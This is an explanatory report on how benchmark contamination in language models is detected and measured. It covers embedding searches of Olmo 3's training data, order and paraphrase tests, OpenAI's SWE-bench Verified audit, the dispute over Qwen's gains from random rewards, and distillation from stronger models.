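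Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% before reinforcement learning to 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the rise probably came from training on the puzzles themselves, but reinforcement learning on other problems could also have improved the model's logic. Comparing puzzles that had copies in the training data with puzzles of the same size that had none would help separate the two explanations.

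### Searching for the same problem in other words

To find soft contamination, auditors compare meanings instead of strings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For a test question with vector a and a training text with vector b, the cosine similarity is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

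Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two problems about inclined planes can have a high similarity and still need different solutions, so a language model then checks whether the closest matches are real duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues applied this method to about 260 gigabytes of text from Olmo 3's training data, covering 1% of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For each test item, they took 100 close matches from each of five datasets and had one of Google's Gemini models judge every pair. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs the first one flagged.

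Researchers found duplicates for all the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. They then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs to see how many each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
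| GPT-3 (13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates are low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which probably removed the duplicates that were easiest to catch. They still show that a developer who reports removing overlapping n-grams may have left most of the soft contamination in place.

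The 100% figure for MBPP reflects how elementary the test is as well as how much of it leaked. One exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain several such functions.

The CodeForces figure is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call their counts lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pre-training text and their hand check showed that the first judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms push the count up. With up to 500 pairs per problem, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would flag about 78% of the problems even if none had a real duplicate. The hand-labelled sample of 190 pairs is too small to rule out a rate that low. For MBPP, around 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, which is far too many to be false alarms.

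### What soft contamination does to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test, then measured its accuracy on both halves and on a related test. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and MuSR here means only the murder mysteries in that test. Where the researchers tried several kinds of reworded duplicate, the table shows the kind that raised accuracy most on the trained half.

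| Test | Before | Exact copies (trained half / other half) | Reworded duplicates (trained half / other half) | Related test, before and after reworded duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it had not trained on as on those it had. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, a gain that extends to new items from the same test but not to related tests. It is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. Fine-tuning on non-duplicate texts with high similarity scores barely changed the MuSR score, so a shared topic was not enough to produce the gain.

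The evidence that the gains don't extend to related tests is weak. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test for MuSR, a set of detective stories, so that related test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The score on the related programming test for MBPP did rise, by almost 12 points. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the fine-tuning data, so some of the gains may come from Olmo 3 learning Claude's way of reasoning.

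Another experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. In the MBPP search, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates, or 4 duplicates of a given item per 10,000 training examples. The researchers therefore put 4 reworded duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher in accuracy on the other 125 mysteries than they did after fine-tuning without the duplicates.

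"Natural rate" describes this dose only loosely, because the rate comes from MBPP and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Duplicating 125 mysteries at once also made 5% of the fine-tuning set resemble MuSR. In the Olmo model, the contaminated and clean runs were level on the other 125 mysteries after five passes, and part of the later 11.4-point gap came from the clean run getting worse. The experiment shows that reworded duplicates can raise a score substantially, but not that they did so for any released model.

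### Testing a model without its training text

If auditors have a model's parameters, they can calculate the probability the model assigns to the text of a test question. Training on a text raises its probability, so an unusually high value suggests that the model was trained on the question. One version of this likelihood test averages only the least probable tokens, because a few surprising words usually appear in an unfamiliar text but not in a memorised one.

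It is hard to decide what counts as an unusually high probability. A model can assign high probability to a question it has never seen if the wording is plain and conventional. Auditors therefore compare test questions with similar ones the model can't have seen. If the comparison questions are newer or written in a different style, the results may reflect those differences instead of a leak. A single question seen once among trillions of tokens is also likely to leave only a faint signal. Spiesberger and colleagues add that tests of this kind usually depend on matching strings, so they are unlikely to detect soft contamination.

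*CleanScore* describes a test from 2024 that uses the order of the questions. A model that trained on the published file should find the questions more probable in their published order than in a shuffled one. The auditor calculates the probability of the whole file in its original order and in N random orders. If k of the shuffled versions are at least as probable as the original, the p-value is:

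p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

If none of 999 shuffles is as probable as the original order, p is 0.001. This is strong evidence of exposure, provided the published order is arbitrary. If the physics problems run from easy to hard or follow a textbook's chapters, a model might assign the original order a higher probability without having seen it.

The order test misses leaks in which the questions reached the model separately or in a different order. It also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to given texts, which a company's interface may not supply. Auditors who can only read a model's answers sometimes give it the beginning of a question and check whether it reproduces the rest.

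### Comparing original questions with rewritten ones

Auditors can also rewrite the test, which requires nothing but the model's answers. A model that memorised the original wording should do better on it than on a paraphrase. Because the paraphrase may be slightly harder or easier, auditors subtract the gap for a reference model that they believe is clean:

excess = (original − rewritten) for the tested model − (original − rewritten) for the reference model

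Suppose the 2026 physics model solves 71 of 100 original problems and 64 of the rewritten versions, while a clean model solves 50 and 48. The 2026 model's score drops by 7 points and the clean model's by 2, so the excess drop is 5 points. If the 2026 model solved 13 problems only in the original wording and 6 only in the new wording, the standard error of its 7-point drop is about 4.3 points. A test of 100 problems therefore can't reliably detect an excess of 5 points.

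Comparing two versions of the same question also avoids the confounding in the earlier comparison of AIME 2025 scores, where newer models differed from older ones in more than their exposure to the test questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses rewritten questions for this reason.

A small gap does not rule out leakage, because a model that learned the solution from a reworded duplicate may do equally well on both versions. *CleanScore* also cites a 2025 study that tested twenty ways of updating benchmarks, using ten models and five benchmarks. No method that preserved the questions' meaning significantly improved resistance to contamination across all five.

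Another approach is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. If it scores lower on the later questions, the older ones may have leaked. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) checked how much this drop depends on the way the questions are written. They had a language model write 1,643 mathematics and physics questions based on papers from a 26-month period, and gave them to eight models. Accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher on questions based on papers from after the cutoff, so there was no sign of a leak.

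When the researchers instead blanked out words in abstracts from 400 of the papers, the three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on abstracts published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. On abstracts from an earlier collection, three other models showed a drop of 3.5 to 5.3 points. Rewriting programming problems with known release dates, while keeping their solutions, also removed a decline that earlier researchers had found. The models had probably read many of the papers, but their scores on the rewritten questions didn't show it.

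The fill-in-the-blank result is evidence that the models remembered some of the text, but not that the memory helped them solve problems. Exposure also can't explain the 2.2-point rise. If later questions can differ in difficulty by that much in either direction, harder ones could produce a small decline without any leak.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified relied mainly on getting models to reproduce material from their training data. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request in a public Python project. The model receives the report or request and the code from before the change, and its solution must pass hidden tests. The original solutions are public, so any developer who trains on open-source code may have them in the training data.

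In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns and could change its approach after each one. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks that they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 gave the exact code change for one task after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave a task's description and solution from little more than its ID number. GPT-5 had access to the original solutions and could have leaked hints. To guard against this, OpenAI had a second judge check the strong cases, and OpenAI staff read the ones it published.

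The examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model could recite, and it does not compare success rates on recited tasks with those on the rest. Its claim that score improvements increasingly reflect exposure therefore goes beyond the published evidence.

The best evidence that leakage affects results comes from tasks with flawed tests. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release history. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task description did not clearly ask for it.

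If all 31 successes depended on such memories, they would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped on other tasks, so 6.2 points is only a rough indication. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken.

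Recitation can also show that a model is familiar with a test whose questions are private. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of coloured-grid puzzles that the model receives as grids of numbers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report, quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

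ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. The model could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles and the many articles about them, so the remark isn't evidence that private puzzles leaked. ARC Prize thinks this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles but can't say by how much. It made most of the games in *ARC-AGI-3* private and left some of their mechanics out of the public set.

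### From presence to effect

Most audits leave out a comparison of scores on exposed and unexposed questions. Suppose an audit finds 30 of the 100 physics problems in the company's web crawl. The 2026 model solves 27 of those 30 (90%) and 44 of the other 70 (63%), a gap of 27 percentage points.

The leak may not explain the whole gap, because problems that people copy onto websites may be easier than the rest. In the Olmo 3 search, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. An auditor can estimate the effect of difficulty by testing a reference model that has seen none of the physics problems. If that model solves 21 of the 30 exposed problems and 35 of the other 70, its gap is 20 points. The leak then explains about 7 points on the exposed problems, or about 2 of the 71 points in the full score. With so few problems, the standard error of that 7-point difference is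 about 13 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

As with planted questions, this comparison fails if exposure to one question also helps with others. In the MuSR experiment, training on exact copies raised the score by more than 21 points on both halves of the test, but the halves differed by only 0.6 points. An auditor who relied on that difference would have concluded that the copies had almost no effect.

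The same number of leaked copies can also affect test scores very differently. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that added three copies of six benchmarks to a fine-tuning set. Compared with fine-tuning on a clean set of similar size, this raised the AIME 2025 score by 18 points but left the score on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, unchanged.

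Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports large gains on many benchmarks. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts, in its training corpus. It then tested models on 100 altered questions, and every model scored slightly higher than on the originals. Unless the altered questions were easier, the leak made little difference to the scores. Anthropic left out the score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it had found many of the images in the corpus and could not easily write equivalent questions.

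*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compares contamination with scores across models instead of across questions, using a public set of tax cases. Some questions are about whether a statement follows from the case and the law, and others are about how much tax a person owes. The models either answered directly or translated the case into Prolog, a logic programming language, and left the reasoning to a program.

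To measure contamination, the researchers showed each model the original text of a case among three paraphrases and asked it to pick the original. They placed the original in positions that the model tended to avoid, then corrected for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the model picks the original, and p_e is how often it picks that position when no original is present. A model that picks the original 80% of the time, in a position it would otherwise choose 10% of the time, gets a κ of 0.78. The researchers' lowest estimates ranged from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. A capable model might recognise human writing among machine-made paraphrases without having seen it before, so the quiz may partly measure ability.

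Kordjamshidi and colleagues report that contamination was strongly associated with models' direct answers to the questions about statements, but weakly associated with their answers to both kinds of question when they translated into Prolog. The following figures come from the nine models with published scores for both the quiz and the tasks.

| Setting | Correlation with contamination | Rise in score per 10 points of contamination |
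|---|---|---|
| Statements, direct answer | 0.70 | 1.2 points |
| Statements, through Prolog | 0.75 | 0.6 points |
| Tax owed, direct answer | 0.76 | 7.9 points |
| Tax owed, through Prolog | 0.48 | 0.5 points |

For statements, the correlation is about as strong with Prolog as without it, but the scores rise half as much. Only calculating tax through Prolog gives a clearly weaker correlation, and with nine models even that difference may be due to chance. The researchers say that these correlations don't establish causes. Newer models could have higher values on both measures because they are better and trained on more of the web.

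They therefore changed the amounts of money in the cases. On statements that require arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro's direct score fell from 99% to 86%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 80%. Scores through Prolog mostly held up. Memorised answers would explain the fall in the direct scores, but so would the difficulty of the new set, whose false statements differ from the correct tax by only about 1% to 5%.

GPT-5.1's score fell by 12 points and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 13, although estimated contamination was 47% for GPT-5.1 and 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. If memorization were the main cause, scores should have fallen furthest for the models with the highest contamination.

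## A disputed case: Qwen's mathematics gains from random rewards

In 2025, researchers found that a Qwen language model scored much higher on a mathematics test after reinforcement learning that rewarded its answers at random. Random rewards can't have taught the model which answers were right. Other groups have since attributed the gain to elicitation, to leaked test questions and to the strength of the starting model. They could test these explanations on the same model because its parameters are public.

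### Replacing the answer key with a coin toss

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version, called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with its group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

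A is the answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several substitutes for the correct reward. The model scored 49.4% before this training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

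| What earns a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards are assigned regardless of whether an answer is right. If most of the rewarded answers were right, most of the penalised answers would be right too, and the two effects would cancel, so a high share of right answers among those rewarded would not explain the gains.

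Other model families gained little from random rewards. OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct rewards, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only when the rewards carried some information about the right answer.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues first looked for an existing behavior of Qwen2.5-Math that training might make more frequent. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to write the supposed output itself. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. (The paper's table gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code reached 95.6%.

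If accuracy with and without code had each stayed the same, this change would have raised the score by only about 10 points. The model may also have been using code on the easier problems, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show how much code helps. To test this directly, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. Its score rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4. Code use can therefore explain the differences between families, because more code helps only a model that is good at reasoning in code.

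Code is only part of the explanation, however. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python, rewarding boxed answers stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that training also discourages other unhelpful behavior, such as repetition. Their published comparisons don't combine random rewards with the Python restriction, which would be the most direct test of whether code explains the gain from random rewards.

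### Why random rewards might push in one direction

An explanation based on habits also has to say why random rewards strengthen a habit instead of weakening it half the time. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far each update can move the model. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. For each token, training tries to maximise:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

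The clip function replaces values outside the limits with the nearest limit. Here ε was 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2. A positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once ρ exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once ρ falls below 0.8. With random rewards, the effects of positive and negative advantages cancel on average between these limits. Above 1.2, only negative advantages still have an effect, so updates lower the token's probability on average. Below 0.8, only positive advantages do, so updates raise it on average.

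A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so it never gets the downward push. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets that push as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely, whatever the rewards are.

When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped on average. But some of these runs still reached high scores by chance, and two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the main explanation and add that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

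### The baseline without a chat template

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that was not trained on dialogues formatted this way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official template and 72.2% without it. Their score with the template is close to the starting score that Shao and colleagues report, so the two groups' results are roughly comparable.

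| Condition | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Before training, default template | 49.4% |
| Before training, told to start with Python | 64.4% |
| Before training, with meaningless placeholder text in the prompt | 68.8% |
| Before training, no template | 72.2% |
| After random rewards, default template | 70.8% |
| After correct rewards, default template | 78.5% |

The placeholder text was lorem ipsum, the pseudo-Latin that designers use as filler. Shao and colleagues note that other irrelevant prompts did not always help.

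Compared with the untrained model run without a template, the model trained on random rewards shows no gain, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 6.3. A fully fair comparison would also run the trained models without the template, because they might also do better that way. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* among the seven papers whose starting scores they question. In quite a few of the cases they examined, the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. They conclude that better prompts and settings could have produced the same improvement without training.

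This is strong evidence that most of the 21.4 points came from elicitation, meaning that the model could already produce the answers before this training. But a prompt can elicit a memorized answer as well as a method for working one out.

Wu and colleagues take the missing gain as a sign of memory recall, but their results are mixed. When they showed the model only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it answered 53.6% correctly without the template and 20.2% with it, so the template suppresses recall. But the template also lowered the model's average score on two newer tests whose questions it can hardly have memorised, from 6.9% to 3.5% on AIME 2025 and from 9.5% to 5.8% on the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench. Both tests are small, but the results suggest that the template interferes with solving problems as well as with remembering them.

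### Completing questions the model has only partly seen

Wu and colleagues designed the truncated questions to test for leakage, and counted how often the model reproduced the missing part exactly. In one example, a related Qwen model received only the opening words of a question about how many whole numbers n satisfy a condition. It supplied the condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then answered correctly.

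The table shows exact completions when the model saw the first 60% of each question.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nobody could guess the wording of half the questions in MATH-500, so the test shows that Qwen had seen them. The comparison with Llama and the newer tests matters because some endings are predictable. Given the first 80% of each question, even Llama completed 17.8% of the questions in MATH-500 and 10% of those in AIME 2025.

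The test is weaker evidence about whether the model remembered the answers. A model that has reconstructed a question can then solve it, so it may have worked out many of the 53.6% of answers it got right. And if the model already knew the answers, leakage alone doesn't explain why it gave so many more of them after training. Leakage and elicitation are compatible here, because the model could have learned the answers from leaked data and the random-reward training could then have elicited them.

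The two are also hard to separate in the training text. Wu and colleagues found that the model's continuations often contained coherent reasoning and Python code, which suggests that it was trained on benchmark problems with worked solutions in code. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model still did well when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is evidence against simple recall of answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories, so its habit of writing code may partly be a response to familiar questions.

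AIME lets us compare older and newer questions. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a harder test in 2025, and each year has only 30 questions.

### Random rewards on fresh arithmetic

For a larger test that could not have leaked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions. Their benchmark, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in calculations of 1 to 20 steps. There are 1,000 problems of each length. The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b is the right one, the reward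 is:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,586.5, the reward is about 0.75. Any answer off by between 1 and 10 gets about 0.5.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems or 700 ten-step problems, and tested it on the other 300 of the same length. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse.

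Wu and colleagues say that these results rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation and directly imply contamination. That goes too far, because the two tests differ in much more than whether the questions had leaked:

- A competition problem often depends on choosing a good method, whereas these problems state the calculation in full. A better method can't help much if the difficulty lies in carrying out ten exact calculations without a calculator.
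- The model trained on arithmetic instead of competition mathematics, so the training problems changed along with the test.
- The score measures how close an answer is, whereas MATH-500 counts only correct answers.

The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen on every mathematical task, and it is evidence that correct rewards can do more than elicit memorized answers. For it to support the contamination claim, however, the clean problems would have to resemble MATH-500 in style and difficulty.

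Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training with random rewards, using a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic. They see this as evidence that training retrieved memorised answers and did not encourage the model to write code. But about two-thirds of the MATH-500 answers already contained code before training, so most answers could stay similar even if the rest switched to code.

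### Gains in other model families

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping explanation and the idea that only contaminated models benefit. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping under random rewards and conclude that the effect is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate.

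The paper's own explanation is based on how often the starting model is right. If 4 of its 16 answers to a problem are correct, rewarding each answer by coin toss rewards 6 wrong answers on average. If 14 are correct, it rewards only 1. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to a stronger model. This helps explain why the training does little harm to a strong model, but it is less clear why the model would improve.

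Chen and colleagues report gains for Llama models and QwQ, another model family, as well as Qwen-Math. If these results hold up, gains from random rewards are not limited to Qwen-Math. The results don't rule out leakage, though, because the experiments rely mainly on MATH-500 and some of the models are distilled. The low completion rate for the original Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show what a distilled version learned later. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and others (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

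A January 2026 study by Yan and colleagues revisited leakage by examining memory retrieval inside the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this study also attributes the gains to contamination. Such internal evidence can show that a model retrieves stored answers. To find out how many of the 21.4 points come from retrieval, researchers would have to block it and measure how far the score falls on both leaked and new questions.

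### Using random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues used random rewards to find out what a model is close to being able to do. They tested copies of OLMo-2 7B, saved at different points in its training, on synthetic school mathematics problems. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. For copies saved after mid-training began, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

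The problems were synthetic, so leaked answers can't explain these gains. Earlier training on similar tasks might, because OLMo-2's mid-training text includes task-focused material. Shao and colleagues had found no such gain for OLMo2-7B, but they used a different test, and results in the new study varied so much between runs that a few runs could easily fail to show an effect.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the last copy from pre-training and an early copy from mid-training on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. Both copies were therefore rewarded for the same number of wrong answers. Each combination had 16 runs.

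| Source of the answers | Copy trained | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training copy | Pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training copy | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training copy | Pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training copy | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation, contrary to the account by Chen and colleagues. But the evidence is uneven. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, nearly the entire total for the 16 runs. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The last row is better evidence because its average doesn't depend on a single run.

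The researchers also trained a mid-training copy on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned to solve problems from prompts that contained none, so the gain must have come from an ability it already had, which may have been reasoning or just giving the answer in the required form.

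Mao and colleagues say they are measuring reachability, which they define as the highest expected score a model can reach from its current state with given training methods and a given budget. But many of their most striking figures are the best of 16 or 32 runs, which can be far above the expected score.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It does find some agreement that a strong tendency in the starting model can matter more than the reward, and that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

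The evidence favours elicitation as the immediate cause of the original 21.4-point gain, since removing the template produced about the same score without training. It remains unknown how much of the gain reflects mathematical skill and how much reflects memory of MATH-500. An easy first step would be to split MATH-500 into questions that Qwen can complete from a fragment and questions of similar difficulty that it can't, then compare the gains on each.

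A better experiment would start from a model with public training data and produce four versions of it. Two would train on some of the test's competition problems, with solutions, and two would not. Within each pair, one version would also train on solutions written in code to other problems, and the other would train on the same solutions in prose. Each version would then go through random-reward training. The test would use the best prompt for each version and mix the competition problems used in training with others from the same source that were not added to any version's training.

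| If the gain comes from | It should appear |
|---|---|
| Remembered answers | Only on planted problems |
| The habit of writing code | In the versions trained on code, on planted and unplanted problems |
| The strength of the starting model | In any version with a high starting score, whatever raised it |

Planted answers and practice with code would both raise the starting score, so the researchers would also need to compare versions that start level.

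This would take a lot of computing because results vary between runs. In the group where one run reached 80.0%, the standard deviation was at least 16 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would therefore take about 40 runs of each version, by the earlier formula for the number of training runs. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 chips, so 160 runs would take roughly 31,000 chip-hours, even for a model with only 7 billion parameters.

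## Distillation from stronger proprietary models

Random rewards could only draw on abilities or answers that Qwen already had. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's worked solutions, can give a small model new abilities that took somebody else a great deal of compute to produce. Outsiders find it hard to establish that distillation caused a gain, because companies seldom publish their full training data and only the stronger model's owner can see who has queried it.

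### What the student's compute total leaves out

The developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, stores the answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces this loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Pre-training applies the same calculation to web text.

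On hard problems, reinforcement learning gives a small model much less to learn from than distillation does. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. With distillation, it can learn from every token of a single teacher solution.

Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. A company that distills their models can get some of the resulting gains without using that much compute.

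Suppose the physics company had fine-tuned its 2026 model on 800,000 solutions from a competitor's model, each 5,000 tokens long. By the 6 × N × D rule, this would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.04% of the 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the company's pre-training run. If the competitor had used 10²⁶ FLOP to train that model, 24 times the compute of the company's pre-training run, the company's total would not include it, and the company's model would look remarkably efficient.

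Adding all of the teacher's 10²⁶ FLOP to the student's total would overstate the compute used for the student, because the competitor would have trained the teacher anyway. Under the definition of an effect, a better measure would be how much more compute the physics company would have needed to solve 71 problems without the teacher. The company would have to train another model to find out.

### One small model, with and without a teacher

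*DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper from DeepSeek, makes a comparison of this kind between two versions of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. DeepSeek trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. It fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples produced mostly with its much larger R1 model.

| Test | Reinforcement learning (%) | Distillation (%) | Difference (points) |
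|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |

Both versions started from the same parameters, so a better base model can't explain the difference. But their budgets were very unequal, because the distilled version benefited from R1's pre-training and long reinforcement learning run, while the other version had only its own run. The table shows that distilling a strong model works better than a moderate amount of independent training, but not that it would work better than reinforcement learning with the same total compute. DeepSeek's researchers expected that progress beyond the best existing models would still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

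Two years earlier, distillation had looked much less effective. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the models scored little better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not what made its answers accurate. Training on more ChatGPT conversations hardly helped, whereas starting from a larger base model did. Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked better than imitating it on everything.

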